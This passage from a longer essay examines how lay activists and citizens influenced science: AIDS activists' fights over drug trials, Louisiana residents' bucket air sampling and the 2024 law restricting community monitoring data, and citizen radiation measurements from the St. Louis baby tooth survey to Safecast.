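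Concorde's result applied to AZT alone, and doctors later applied it too broadly. *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*, a history of the controversy, gives Concorde as one reason many scientists and activists resisted early treatment into the early 2000s, when much better drugs were available. START, a trial of 4,685 people that began in 2009, settled the question in favour of immediate treatment.

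### The fight over saquinavir

After ddC and Concorde, some activists who had campaigned for faster approval began asking the FDA to slow down. The drug in dispute was Hoffmann-La Roche's saquinavir, the first of the protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme that HIV needs to make working copies of itself.

Harrington had doubts about saquinavir as early as 1992, when he sat on the committee reviewing plans for an American trial. Roche had not tested the highest dose that patients could tolerate, and little of the drug seemed to reach the bloodstream. The trial's statisticians had warned that it could miss a moderate benefit. Harrington couldn't get the dose changed. By his account, two senior researchers went into the hallway with Roche's representative, looked over some papers and came back to say that the dose was fine.

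In June 1994 TAG and three other AIDS organisations asked Kessler not to invite Roche to apply for accelerated approval of saquinavir. Accelerated approval was the FDA's new route for drugs with only surrogate-marker evidence. Their *Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994) pointed out that nobody had tested whether CD4 counts predicted benefit for this type of drug. It also complained that Roche had not done the follow-up studies it had promised for ddC. The groups argued that if the FDA approved saquinavir on so little evidence, researchers would have to compare later drugs with one that might not work.

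TAG proposed a large, simple trial of two doses of saquinavir against a placebo. Anyone with a CD4 count below 500 could join and keep taking AZT or similar drugs, and a separate programme would supply saquinavir to the sickest patients. TAG wanted 18,000 participants and expected the trial to take two to five years, according to Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty*. Harrington thought large trials could provide both access and answers. In *Access versus Answers* (1996), he argued that a much bigger ddI trial would have given an answer in six months instead of three years and made a parallel track unnecessary.

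Many activists were furious. Brenda Lein of Project Inform said she answered calls from patients who wanted drugs, while TAG's members talked mainly to each other. More than forty groups presented their views at an FDA hearing that September, and some from the Midwest and the South said activists in New York and San Francisco did not speak for them. Others argued that small companies could not afford long trials and might abandon AIDS research. Harrington later admitted that TAG should have consulted more widely before sending the letter.

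Kessler kept accelerated approval, and nobody ran the 18,000-person trial. But Harrington reports that Roche doubled one of its main trials from 1,500 to 3,000 people in response to TAG's demands. He also says that Abbott Laboratories used a design from TAG to test its own protease inhibitor, ritonavir. Patients received ritonavir or a placebo and could take whatever older drugs they chose.

Abbott's trial produced an answer quickly. It enrolled 1,090 people with counts below 100 and followed them for up to seven months. BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported in early 1996 that 8.4 per cent of the placebo group had died in that time, compared with 4.8 per cent of those on ritonavir. People who had started on ritonavir kept an advantage even after Abbott offered the drug to everyone. Cameron, Heath-Chiozzi and colleagues (1998) found that 16 per cent of them had died after about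 a year, compared with 23 per cent of those who had started on placebo.

These results weaken the claim that a trial must rely on a blood count to be fast. A larger share of participants died in a few months on Abbott's placebo than in three years in either of Concorde's groups. A trial of very sick people can therefore measure survival quickly if the drug is strong enough. With healthier people or a weaker drug, researchers still face the long wait James complained about.

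TAG was right about saquinavir's dose. The FDA approved the drug in December 1995, but the licensed version was weak, and Roche introduced a more potent one two years later. Harrington believes approval in 1994 would have harmed thousands of people, because HIV that becomes resistant to one protease inhibitor can also resist stronger ones. His claim is plausible, but it assumes the FDA would have approved the drug in 1994 if TAG had stayed silent.

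The activists who wanted faster access were right that blood tests could identify a good drug. In March 1996 the FDA approved Merck's protease inhibitor, indinavir, on surrogate markers alone. Hammer (1997) then compared three drugs, including indinavir, with two older ones. About 6 per cent of patients on three drugs developed AIDS or died, against 11 per cent on two. By then doctors could also measure the amount of virus in the blood, which was a better guide than the CD4 count. The new combinations often cut the amount of virus by 99 per cent. Even saquinavir prolonged life when sick patients took it with an older drug.

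If TAG's large trial had begun in late 1994, it might still have been running when doctors learned that combinations with the new drugs worked. Many participants on placebo would then have wanted to leave. Delaney seems to have been right when he warned the FDA in 1991 that patients would not stay in long trials once better drugs appeared.

### Prevention trials that protesters stopped

Activists also tried to stop some trials. Members of ACT UP's Women's Caucus called a planned trial of AZT in pregnant women unethical, but it went ahead. More than a quarter of the babies whose mothers took a placebo became infected with HIV, compared with 8 per cent of those whose mothers took AZT. If the protesters had succeeded, doctors would have waited longer for one of the most useful findings of the epidemic.

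In Cambodia protesters did succeed. In 2004 researchers planned to test whether a daily pill of tenofovir, an AIDS drug, could prevent HIV infection. They wanted to enrol 960 women in Phnom Penh, most of them sex workers. The Women's Network for Unity, a sex workers' organisation, demanded decades of medical cover in case the drug caused lasting harm. The researchers offered care during the trial but said they could not fund insurance for so long, and pointed to tenofovir's good safety record in people with HIV. Prime Minister Hun Sen stopped the trial that August, before anyone had enrolled.

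A similar trial was already under way in Douala, Cameroon, with 400 women. ACT UP's Paris chapter and a Cameroonian group complained that the trial offered poor counselling, lacked female condoms and gave French-speaking women written information in English. They also wanted guaranteed treatment for anyone who became infected. Family Health International, the American organisation running the trial, replied that it provided condoms and counselling and would refer infected women for care. Cameroon's government suspended the trial in February 2005.

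The trial also had sites in Ghana and Nigeria, and the Nigerian one closed early too. *Tenofovir Disoproxil Fumarate for Prevention of HIV Infection in Women* (Peterson et al., 2007) reported two infections among women on the drug and six among those on placebo. Eight infections are too few to rule out luck, though the difference looks promising.

The first clear evidence that such a pill could work came in 2010 from iPrEx, a trial of 2,499 men and transgender women who had sex with men. Participants received either a placebo or a pill that combined tenofovir with a second drug. Robert Grant and colleagues recorded 64 infections in the placebo group and 36 in the pill group, a reduction of 44 per cent. In a sample from the pill group, blood tests detected the medication in about half of the uninfected participants but in only 9 per cent of those who caught HIV, so many of those infected had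 probably not been taking their pills.

iPrEx does not show what the stopped trials would have found, since it tested a different pill in different people. FEM-PrEP, a later trial of the combined pill among women in Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania, recorded 33 infections on the drug and 35 on placebo, and most of the women had not taken it regularly. The protests certainly cost researchers data, but nobody can say how many infections an earlier answer would have prevented.

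The protesters' demands influenced later trials. In 2007 the United Nations AIDS programme (UNAIDS) and AVAC, an American advocacy group, published *Good Participatory Practice*, a set of guidelines for HIV prevention trials, which they revised in 2011. Under the guidelines, researchers should start consulting communities while the protocol can still change and continue until after they have reported the results. They should also settle in advance the issues that had caused trouble in Cambodia and Cameroon, including what care participants will get if they become infected or the drug harms them. The guidelines are voluntary and give communities no veto.

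In October 2024, the World Medical Association extended the idea to all medical research when it revised the Declaration of Helsinki, its statement of research ethics. Under the revision, researchers should engage participants and their communities before, during and after a study, and enable them to take part in its design. The declaration calls for this engagement to be "meaningful" but gives no criteria for judging whether it is.

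Evidence that involving patients and the public improves trials is modest. Joanna Crocker and colleagues pooled earlier studies in *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention in clinical trials* (2018) and found that involvement raised the odds of enrolling by 16 per cent. If 50 of every 100 people invited would normally join, about 54 would join with involvement. They found too few studies to tell whether involvement kept people in trials. Neither enrolment nor retention shows whether a trial's conclusion is correct, because researchers can fill a trial and keep everyone in it while measuring the wrong thing.

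### What would have changed anyway

Some of the changes activists demanded had other powerful supporters. Vice President Dan Quayle's Council on Competitiveness, for example, backed the plan that became accelerated approval. The FDA had been giving some cancer patients unapproved drugs for years before AIDS activists invented the parallel track. The FDA would probably have loosened its rules somewhat without the activists.

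Approval based on CD4 counts was less inevitable. The British government refused to license ddI on that evidence, although its scientists had access to the same research. Britain's activists were less vocal, but the country also had far fewer patients, and its doctors were more sceptical of new treatments, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of activism.

AIDS deaths fell sharply after 1996, mainly because of protease inhibitors, which company chemists had designed. Activists can claim more credit for how quickly doctors learned to use these drugs, though the best evidence for this comes from Harrington, who was defending his own campaign. The link between protest and outcome is clearest in Cambodia and Cameroon, where governments halted trials that researchers wanted to continue.

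## How did residents near chemical plants get their air samples accepted?

AIDS activists could influence drug trials because researchers needed patients to enrol. But agencies could monitor the air near a refinery without the cooperation of the people living beside it, so those residents had to produce measurements that an agency would find hard to ignore.

In 1995 the lawyer Edward Masry was suing an oil refinery on behalf of residents of Contra Costa County, California, when its fumes made him ill. He called the local, state and federal authorities, who told him their monitors had detected no problem. Masry then hired an engineer to design the bucket, an air sampler that ordinary people could afford, according to *About The Bucket*, a history of the device by the activist group Louisiana Bucket Brigade. Denny Larson of the campaign group Communities for a Better Environment wrote a manual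 for building and using it. The bucket spread through California's refinery towns and then to Louisiana.

### What happens to a sample

The sampler is a five-gallon plastic container, originally a paint bucket, with an empty bag inside. The bag is made of Tedlar, a plastic that reacts with few chemicals. When the smell is bad enough, a resident opens the bag's valve and switches on a small battery-powered vacuum cleaner, which pulls air out of the space around the bag. This lowers the pressure in the bucket, so outside air flows through a steel tube into the bag and inflates it within three to six minutes. The resident then closes the valve and ships the bag overnight to a commercial laboratory.

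The laboratory analyses the air with TO-15, the same procedure regulators use for their own samples. A technician sends the air through a gas chromatograph, a long thin tube that different chemicals pass through at different speeds, so they come out one after another. A mass spectrometer then breaks each chemical into charged fragments and sorts them by mass. Software compares the fragments with the patterns of about 100 toxic gases, and the strength of the signal shows how much of each gas the bag held. The result is an average concentration over the few minutes it took to fill the bag.

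The bucket cost about $75 and each bag $15, while the steel canisters that agencies used cost $2,000. But the laboratory charged $500 a sample, so residents could not afford to take many.

*Buckets of Resistance* (Ottinger, 2010) describes what officials thought could go wrong with residents' air samples. Jim Hazlett, who was in charge of toxic air monitoring at the Louisiana Department of Environmental Quality (LDEQ), told Ottinger that the bags were often contaminated with chemicals that had never been in the air. Other officials suggested that residents might store the bags badly or take samples near a cigarette or an idling car.

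A laboratory can check for dirty bags by analysing an unused one, since anything it finds must have come from the bag or its handling. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran such tests in California. Its regional office also approved a quality plan for the Contra Costa project because it judged the data good enough to give residents and local officials extra information. But the EPA wrote in its summary that the tests had only "partially addressed" the doubts. Activists have called the bucket "EPA-approved" ever since, and the Louisiana Bucket Brigade describes its data as "just as good" as the agency's, which goes well beyond what the EPA approved.

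A more direct test took place around Houston and Galveston in 2002 and 2003. When the air smelled bad, residents filled a bucket bag and a steel canister at the same time, and an EPA laboratory analysed both. The results agreed well in only some cases. A single bucket reading is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it does not reliably give an exact figure.

### Mossville and Norco

Mossville is a largely African American community in southwest Louisiana with more than 40 industrial facilities within ten miles. Residents started sampling the air in September 1998. According to the Louisiana Bucket Brigade, the first samples contained vinyl chloride, ethylene dichloride and benzene at levels above those in the state's standards. Benzene, which can cause leukaemia, later turned up at more than 220 times the level in the state's standard. The EPA brought in its own equipment and measured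 even higher levels. Regulators then fined companies and made some of them install monitors at their boundaries. Activists told Ottinger that the EPA had traced high benzene readings in Mossville to a large, uncovered pile of contaminated rags.

In Norco, upriver from New Orleans, some homes in the African American neighbourhood of Diamond stood about fifty feet from a Shell chemical plant. A bucket sample taken there in 1998 contained high levels of several chemicals, including the solvent methyl ethyl ketone. Environmental agencies confirmed the result with their own samples and traced the chemicals to a leak at the plant.

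Diamond's residents wanted Shell to buy their homes so they could move away. In 2002, after they had campaigned for years, Shell agreed to buy out those who wanted to leave. The buckets clearly led officials to the leak, but their part in the buyout is harder to judge because Shell also faced a long and very public protest.

A few months after the campaign ended, Shell and the neighbouring Motiva refinery began paying for extensive air monitoring in Norco. Ottinger thinks the buckets probably helped prompt this. But the companies copied all of LDEQ's methods and used the results to announce that Norco's air met state standards. Residents now had far more monitoring than before, but most of it averaged pollution over periods too long to show the short releases they had complained about.

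### How standards both helped and hurt

Ottinger argues that official standards were both the residents' best asset and their biggest obstacle. Using the approved laboratory method helped them because officials trusted the analysis even when they distrusted the bag used to collect the air. Activists told her that regulators almost never acted on complaints about smells alone, but sometimes did when residents included a laboratory result.

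The obstacle was how Louisiana defined healthy air. The state limits the average concentrations of about 100 toxic chemicals over either eight hours or a year. Chemicals that cause cancer generally have annual limits, because regulators expect the danger to come from long exposure. To check the limits, the state's environmental agency, LDEQ, takes an air sample every sixth day by slowly filling a canister over 24 hours. So a release lasting a few minutes has about a five-in-six chance of falling on a day when the agency isn't sampling.

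In the Floodlight investigation *Louisiana communities are left in the dark on toxic air*, Alexander (2026) found that ten of Louisiana's 25 largest industrial air polluters had no public monitor within five miles. Alexander also points out that plant operators know which days the Louisiana Department of Environmental Quality will test, because it publishes its sampling schedule.

Hazlett objected when residents compared their brief samples with these limits. In 2000, for example, activists in New Sarpy reported benzene at three and a half times the Louisiana standard. If that standard is an annual average, benzene would have to stay at that level for more than 100 days to exceed it, assuming there was none for the rest of the year. At 220 times the limit, as in Mossville, about 40 hours would be enough. Neither sample could prove a violation, but the Mossville reading gave officials a much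 stronger reason to check how long the pollution had lasted.

Hazlett was right about the comparison, but residents were also questioning the standard itself. They believed that repeated bursts of pollution made them ill even when the yearly average was low. Comparing more averages with the limit can't test that belief, because the limit is based on the assumption that the average is what matters. Regulators can take short exposures into account, as North Carolina does with one-hour limits for chemicals that irritate or poison people quickly. But a bucket could not show that the bursts caused disease, because it measures the air and not anyone's health.

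Critics were also right that residents chose when to sample. Samples taken only when the smell is worst don't show what the air is like on an ordinary day, and they can't give a yearly average. Residents who rely on smell will also miss some releases, because people cannot smell benzene until it is far above the concentrations that matter for long-term health. Where several plants stand close together, an air sample from someone's garden doesn't show which plant is responsible.

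### What a two-week average hides

In 2015 the EPA issued a rule requiring oil refineries to measure benzene along their boundaries, known as fencelines. Refineries place small tubes around the site, and each tube absorbs benzene for two weeks before a laboratory analyses it.

Suppose a leak raises the benzene at one tube to 100 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) for 12 hours of a two-week sampling period, and the level is 1 µg/m³ for the other 324 hours. The two-week average is (12 × 100 + 324 × 1) ÷ 336, or about 4.5 µg/m³. A resident who took a bucket sample beside the tube during the leak would have measured 100 µg/m³.

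The rule has an "action level" of 9 µg/m³, above which a refinery must find the cause and fix it. This level applies to an annual average, so it can't be compared directly with the 4.5. For each two-week period, the refinery subtracts its lowest tube reading from its highest, which removes most of the benzene that has drifted in from elsewhere. It then averages those differences over 26 periods. If the cleanest tube in the example read 1 µg/m³, the difference is about 3.5. If the tubes show no difference for the rest of the year, the annual average is only 0.14. The refinery would need about 66 such leaks in a year, more than one a week, to reach the action level.

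A yearly average makes sense for finding steady leaks from tanks and valves, which can expose neighbours to benzene for years without anyone noticing. But a refinery can comply with the rule and still occasionally pollute the air heavily for a night.

### Did residents change official testing?

Refineries began monitoring benzene at their fencelines in 2018. Within five years, the number of refineries above the action level had halved, according to the Environmental Integrity Project, a legal group that represents communities near industry. Floodlight's *America's air monitors are disappearing. So is your power to expose polluters* cites this as evidence that better monitoring reduces pollution. There was no comparison group of refineries without the monitoring rule, but having to measure benzene and fix the causes of high readings plausibly made a difference.

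The evidence that buckets led to the rule is weaker. Residents had been asking for measurements at plant boundaries for twenty years, and the EPA eventually required them. But the EPA also had its own reasons, since fenceline monitors catch leaks that companies miss. If the residents' main argument had persuaded the agency, it would have required short samples as well as two-week ones.

The rule also covers only one chemical. In August 2023, a leak at Marathon's refinery in Garyville, Louisiana, started a large fire. The refinery's fenceline monitors measured only benzene, and the nearest state monitor measured ozone. California requires Marathon's Los Angeles refinery to monitor more than 15 pollutants continuously. Colorado has made four industrial plants install real-time monitors, which would also record brief releases.

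Scientists have since supported the residents' complaint that official figures miss much of the pollution. In 2023 researchers from Johns Hopkins University drove a mobile laboratory through the industrial corridor between Baton Rouge and New Orleans. In 14 of the 15 places they studied, they found higher cancer risks from toxic emissions than the EPA had estimated.

Residents succeeded most clearly in getting federal money. In 2022 the EPA set aside more than $50 million for community air monitoring and selected 132 projects. Ottinger told Mississippi Free Press that, through the grants, the EPA recognised that such projects could be useful to regulators as well as residents. But the EPA had not changed what it accepted as proof. It had written in 2020 that low-cost sensors "should not be used in a regulatory context", though they could help to find pollution hot spots.

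Many of the new projects used electronic sensors, which take readings continuously and so record both the peaks and the average. Ottinger had suggested in 2010 that activists use real-time monitors for this reason. Cynthia Robertson, who runs the non-profit Micah 6:8 Mission in Sulphur, Louisiana, began with sensors that cost about $300 each and measure soot and other fine particles. Every morning she posted colour-coded readings on Facebook, and neighbours with lung disease checked them before gardening. She later used an EPA grant to buy a pair of more advanced stations for about $55,000 each.

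These sensors are less precise than official monitors, cannot reliably measure every toxic gas, and sometimes break down or go offline. *Who Knows What's in Our Air?*, by Sankaran, Cane and colleagues, mapped one popular brand in greater New Orleans in 2025 and found 11 active sensors and 20 inactive ones, alongside three official monitors. Across the country, the nearest monitor of either kind was on average more than nine miles from an industrial facility, so volunteers had filled only part of the gap in coverage.

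Robertson says she appealed to LDEQ about her readings but saw no sign that it would investigate. Brian Tusa, who heads the agency's surveillance division, said he didn't know of any community group sharing its data with LDEQ. He said the agency typically can't use outside results because it doesn't know how good they are.

### Louisiana's 2024 law

In May 2024 Louisiana passed the Community Air Monitoring Reliability Act, which the Louisiana Chemical Association, an industry group, helped draft. Under the law, a group that monitors the air to allege a violation must use EPA-approved methods. The Louisiana Department of Environmental Quality (LDEQ) may not fine a company or take it to court based on community data that don't meet this requirement, and nobody else may use such data to allege a violation. Even data that meet every requirement cannot prove a violation on their own. Groups that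 publish readings must explain the uncertainties and the relevant standards. The law exempts companies' own monitoring.

A bucket sample would probably fail, because the TO-15 method is designed for steel canisters. Approved laboratory analysis, which got bucket samples considered in the 1990s, would no longer be enough. Official equipment would be far more expensive. A single approved monitor typically costs tens of thousands of dollars, and LDEQ has put the cost of a complete monitoring site at $791,000, plus at least $150,000 a year to run.

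The association's president, David Cresson, says the law makes sure data used for enforcement meet minimum federal standards, and that residents can still monitor the air for their own information. Tony Long of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, defending a similar law there, said nobody would want to be "stopped for speeding on an uncalibrated speed gun". His point is reasonable when it comes to fines, especially given the mixed results in Houston. Community data arguably shouldn't be enough to prove a violation alone, because even an accurate reading may not show which plant the pollution came from.

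But regulators can use a reading without treating it as proof. In Norco and Mossville, bucket results led agencies to take their own measurements. The Environmental Law Institute's *Louisiana's Law Targets Community Air Monitoring* (2024) warns that the new law is so broad that it might stop LDEQ from using community data even as a reason to investigate. It adds that the law's supporters gave no examples of misleading community data and that courts already have ways to deal with weak evidence. EPA rules allow any "credible evidence" in enforcement cases, and the agency told Louisiana before the vote that the bill appeared to conflict with those rules.

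Events in West Virginia suggest that the industry was concerned about more than accuracy. Legislators there drafted a compromise that would have let regulators use community data from monitors that met their manufacturers' standards. The industry refused to support it, and an official at the chemical company Chemours wrote in an email that it "essentially codifies what we are trying to prevent". Manufacturers' standards may be weaker than the EPA's, so a company could honestly doubt them, but the email is difficult to explain if the company wanted only better data.

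In May 2025 six community groups, including Robertson's, challenged the Louisiana law in federal court. They argue that it violates their right to free speech, because a group can freely announce that the air is clean but needs expensive equipment to say that the air violates the law. Their lawyers read the law as allowing penalties of up to $32,500 a day, plus $1 million for deliberate violations. The state argues, as quoted in Public Citizen's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Combined Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), that the law controls only what evidence LDEQ may use in its own enforcement. The groups have a good answer on at least one point, since the requirement to explain uncertainties applies to "any release or communication" of the data. In September 2025 the groups asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. A year later, Floodlight still described the law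 as in force.

Some residents had stopped monitoring by then, including Kimbrelle Kyereh, who lives a few hundred feet from chemical storage tanks in St. Rose and gave up taking air samples in her garden after the law passed. Robertson stopped posting on Facebook but later worked with scientists at Carnegie Mellon University on a website that publishes daily readings, knowing that this might break the law. Another group, the Louisiana Environmental Action Network, planned monitors in 27 communities but had installed them in only four when the Trump administration cancelled its grant in 2025. The group put the readings from those four online. Cresson told the Louisiana Illuminator (*Citizen-led pollution monitoring persists in Louisiana, despite law that limits its use*) that his association was reviewing the data and hoped to work with the group on any problem whose source it could verify.

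Kentucky and Ohio passed similar laws in 2025, while bills in West Virginia failed. The federal government has also eased its requirements. In April 2024 the EPA tightened its limits on toxic emissions from more than 200 chemical plants and told many of them to measure six cancer-causing chemicals at their fencelines. In July 2025 President Trump gave 52 plants two-year exemptions, which let them put off fenceline monitoring until 2028. He argued that the necessary technology was not available, which Michael Koerber, a former deputy director of the EPA's air quality planning office, disputes. Community organisations have sued over the exemptions. By September 2026 more than 60 facilities had exemptions, and the EPA was considering whether to scrap the rule.

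## How good were citizens' radiation measurements?

When residents near Houston took air samples in bucket bags and official canisters side by side, the results agreed well in only some cases. Citizens' radiation measurements have a better record, and scientists have had more official data to compare them with. Citizens could use their measurements to check an official figure, or to supply one for a place or time that officials had missed. Getting officials to measure differently was harder, and accurate data alone was rarely enough.

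### Strontium in milk teeth

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The explosions threw strontium-90, a radioactive form of the metal strontium, high into the air, and rain and snow gradually brought it down. Strontium behaves chemically like calcium, so grass took it up from the soil, cows ate the grass, and it passed into their milk. In children it settled in growing bones and teeth. Strontium-90 loses half its radioactivity in about 28 years.

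In 1958 the US Public Health Service reported on milk from five cities, and the milk from St. Louis had the most strontium-90. The Service said that someone who drank such milk for life would receive only a quarter of the safe amount, but many physicists doubted that any amount was safe. The public also had very little information about how much strontium people had in their bodies. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American bomb tests, had been analysing bones from autopsies, but *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) notes that the public hardly knew about the programme and that the Commission had not asked the families' permission.

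That August the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested in *Nature* that researchers could use milk teeth. Children lose them anyway, and the crown of a tooth barely changes once it has formed, so its strontium content reflects the diet at that time. A front tooth forms around birth and falls out about seven years later, so the teeth that families were throwing away in 1958 held a record of strontium levels from about 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb.

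The Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information began collecting baby teeth in December. Scientists at Washington University helped found the committee, so it was never purely a lay group. But according to Missouri Encyclopedia, only 36 of its 185 founding members were doctors, and more than half of the members were women, many of them from civic organisations. Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the survey, and women volunteers ran the collection.

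The survey's organizers handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and promoted the survey on children's television. Each child who sent in a tooth got a badge reading "I gave my tooth to science". The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet from about 1960, reports that 10,000 teeth arrived in one month that spring. Volunteers telephoned parents for missing details and numbered every tooth. Volunteer dentists then recorded each tooth's condition.

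Professionals measured the strontium in the teeth. A commercial laboratory in New Jersey analysed the first ones, and from 1961 Washington University's dental school had its own laboratory, paid for by the Public Health Service. One tooth held far too little material to analyse, so technicians combined teeth from children born in the same period. This gave reliable averages but did not show how much strontium an individual child had absorbed.

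*Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (Reiss, 1961) reported the first results in *Science*, based on 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. A check showed that teeth and bones that had developed in the same conditions contained strontium and calcium in the same ratio, so teeth could be used in place of bone. Strontium levels were roughly three times as high in children born in 1954 as in those born in 1951.

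The volunteers' work was uneven. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) quotes a furious note from a dentist who had received boxes of teeth upside down, with the cards bent and facing the wrong way. If volunteers sometimes attached a tooth to the wrong card, some teeth would have been assigned to the wrong birth year. Random mistakes of this kind make the years look more alike, so they could have hidden part of the increase but not created it.

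Later results also suggest that the errors were small, because strontium levels in the teeth followed a regular pattern that badly muddled records would not have produced. Harold Rosenthal, whose laboratory at Washington University analysed the teeth, compared them with the milk on sale when the children were born. His *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* reports that the strontium in bottle-fed children's front teeth rose in proportion to the strontium in milk. For each gram of calcium, a front tooth contained about 63 per cent as much strontium as the milk did.

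Rosenthal also compared regions. Front teeth from children born in St. Louis in 1957 contained 2.8 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium (a picocurie is about two radioactive decays a minute). Teeth from California contained 1.5, and teeth from East Texas and New Orleans 3.4. The southern figure came from only seven combined samples, but it suggests that some places had higher levels than St. Louis, which had ranked highest among the five cities whose milk the government first tested.

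The survey therefore filled a gap. It did less to correct official figures, because the tooth measurements largely agreed with the government's milk measurements. Critics and officials disagreed mainly about how much strontium was dangerous, and the survey did not study the children's health.

Some governments measured teeth themselves. Switzerland's health office ran a programme with results for children born from 1950 onwards. *Plutonium from Above-Ground Nuclear Tests in Milk Teeth*, a Swiss study that used the collected teeth, says officials restarted the programme after the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and that the results reassured the public about food. It is unclear whether the Swiss got the idea from St. Louis or directly from Kalckar.

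### How much the teeth influenced the test ban

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. According to The Appendix, the tooth survey "ultimately persuaded" President Kennedy to sign. Reiss's husband Eric, also a doctor, presented the results to Congress that year, and their son remembered Kennedy phoning Reiss to discuss them. Kennedy had also spoken on television that July about children with cancer in their bones.

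But Kennedy had other reasons to want a treaty. Burr and Montford, who edited 65 declassified American documents on the negotiations, emphasise his fear that many more countries, above all China, would get nuclear weapons. They also describe strong worldwide public concern about fallout, which had grown since 1954, when an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The treaty did not cover underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections to detect them. The tooth survey probably added to the concern about fallout, especially in the United States, but there is little evidence that it was the deciding factor.

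Some claims about the survey's influence don't fit the dates. Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that the survey probably contributed to President Eisenhower's decision to suspend testing, but he announced the suspension in August 1958, four months before the survey began. Writers also often cite the finding that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium in their teeth as those born in 1950. Those children were babies when the treaty was signed and did not lose their front teeth until about 1970, so the finding came too late to influence the treaty.

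Most front teeth available by mid-1963 came from children born no later than about 1957. These teeth contained roughly fifteen times as much strontium as those of children born in 1951, partly because the earlier teeth contained almost none.

The survey had kept donors' childhood addresses, so researchers could later use its records to study a question nobody had asked in 1958: whether cancer was more common among people who had grown up near Coldwater Creek, north of St. Louis, which waste from wartime uranium processing had contaminated. In *Cancer Incidence and Childhood Residence Near the Coldwater Creek Radioactive Waste Site*, Leung, Tang and colleagues (2025) traced 4,209 donors and asked whether they had had cancer. Thirty per cent of those who had lived within a kilometre of the creek had had cancer, compared with 24 per cent of those who had lived more than 20 kilometres away.

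After adjusting for differences such as sex and family background, the team could not rule out chance as the explanation for the difference in all cancers combined. The difference was clearer for cancers that radiation is known to cause in people exposed as children. But only 139 participants had lived within a kilometre of the creek, and the researchers used distance from it as a rough substitute for radiation exposure. They had not yet measured radioactivity from the creek in the teeth.

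### Sheep farmers and the wrong kind of soil

After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, heavy rain washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. In June the British government banned the sale and slaughter of sheep from the affected farms. Officials expected the ban to last about three weeks, because they thought the caesium would soon bind to the soil and stop reaching the grass.

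Their prediction relied on research into clay soils, which hold caesium tightly. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so plants took it up again and the sheep went on eating it. The government soon extended the ban indefinitely and did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and told their story in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). Scientists, not the farmers, eventually worked out the chemistry of caesium in peat and identified the mistake. But the farmers knew how much the ground varied across a hill, and they distrusted forecasts that treated a large area as uniform. When the three weeks passed and nothing improved, they had good reason to doubt the next forecast too.

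The farmers were more directly right about a field experiment. Scientists wanted to know whether bentonite, a clay that binds caesium, would keep it out of the sheep. They spread different amounts on fenced plots and put sheep in each. The farmers objected that hill sheep roam open ground and lose condition when penned in, so the sheep in the experiment would not be like those on the hills. According to Wynne, the scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason, without acknowledging that the farmers had warned them.

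This was a sound criticism of a protocol, and it didn't require any knowledge of radiation. AIDS activists had similarly objected that uniform trial subjects were unlike the patients who would take the drug. But researchers needed those activists' help to fill trials, and the Cumbrian farmers had little comparable power. The farmers depended on officials to test their animals and approve their sale.

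Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials at first blamed Chernobyl. Scientists could tell the sources apart because fresh reactor fallout contains both caesium-134, which loses half its radioactivity in two years, and caesium-137, which takes 30. Later measurements indicated that only about half the caesium in the area came from Chernobyl. The rest was older and came from bomb tests and the 1957 fire, so the farmers were right that there was an earlier source.

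The farmers took no readings of their own, so they could not check the official figures or fill gaps in them. They spotted weaknesses in the official investigation, but Wynne found little sign that officials changed their methods in response. His evidence comes mainly from interviews with people who had lost income and were angry about it, and he was more interested in why they distrusted the scientists than in how often their technical claims were correct.

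### Geiger counters on car windows

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, people in Japan wanted to know how much radiation was on their own streets, but the government at first published few local readings. Safecast's volunteers began driving around with Geiger counters that April. According to the group's own account, *The Safecast Report* (Brown, Franken and colleagues, 2017), they had collected more than 75 million readings by August 2017 and covered almost all of Japan's major roads.

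Safecast's first devices were the size of a suitcase. In 2013 it introduced the bGeigie Nano, a small device that volunteers solder together from a kit and attach to a car window. It records the radiation level and its GPS position every few seconds. Volunteers upload the readings, which Safecast puts on a public map and lets anyone download and reuse. Laboratories in Japan, Germany and the United States have tested the device.

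A Geiger counter records a count each time radiation triggers its tube. Safecast converts these counts into a dose rate using a figure for caesium-137, the main long-lived contaminant from Fukushima. About 334 counts a minute correspond to one microsievert per hour (µSv/h), a unit that reflects the effect of radiation on the body, so a reading of 100 counts a minute is 100 ÷ 334, or about 0.30 µSv/h. The conversion is less accurate for other radioactive substances because the tube does not respond equally to every kind of radiation.

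Even a perfect counter that averages 100 counts a minute would not show exactly 100 every minute, because atoms decay at random. The typical random error is the square root of the number of counts, so for 100 counts it is 10, or 10 per cent. In five seconds the same counter would register only about eight counts, with a typical error of about three, or 35 per cent. If the true level was 0.30 µSv/h, a single five-second reading could easily be 0.20 or 0.40.

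A longer count from a moving car is more precise but averages over more ground. At 40 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 670 metres in a minute. If the level is 0.30 µSv/h along that stretch except for 55 metres outside one house, where it is 1.0, the one-minute average is about 0.36, which looks unremarkable. A five-second reading could detect the hot spot but would be much less precise. The bGeigie records both figures, and volunteers can drive past again if they see something odd.

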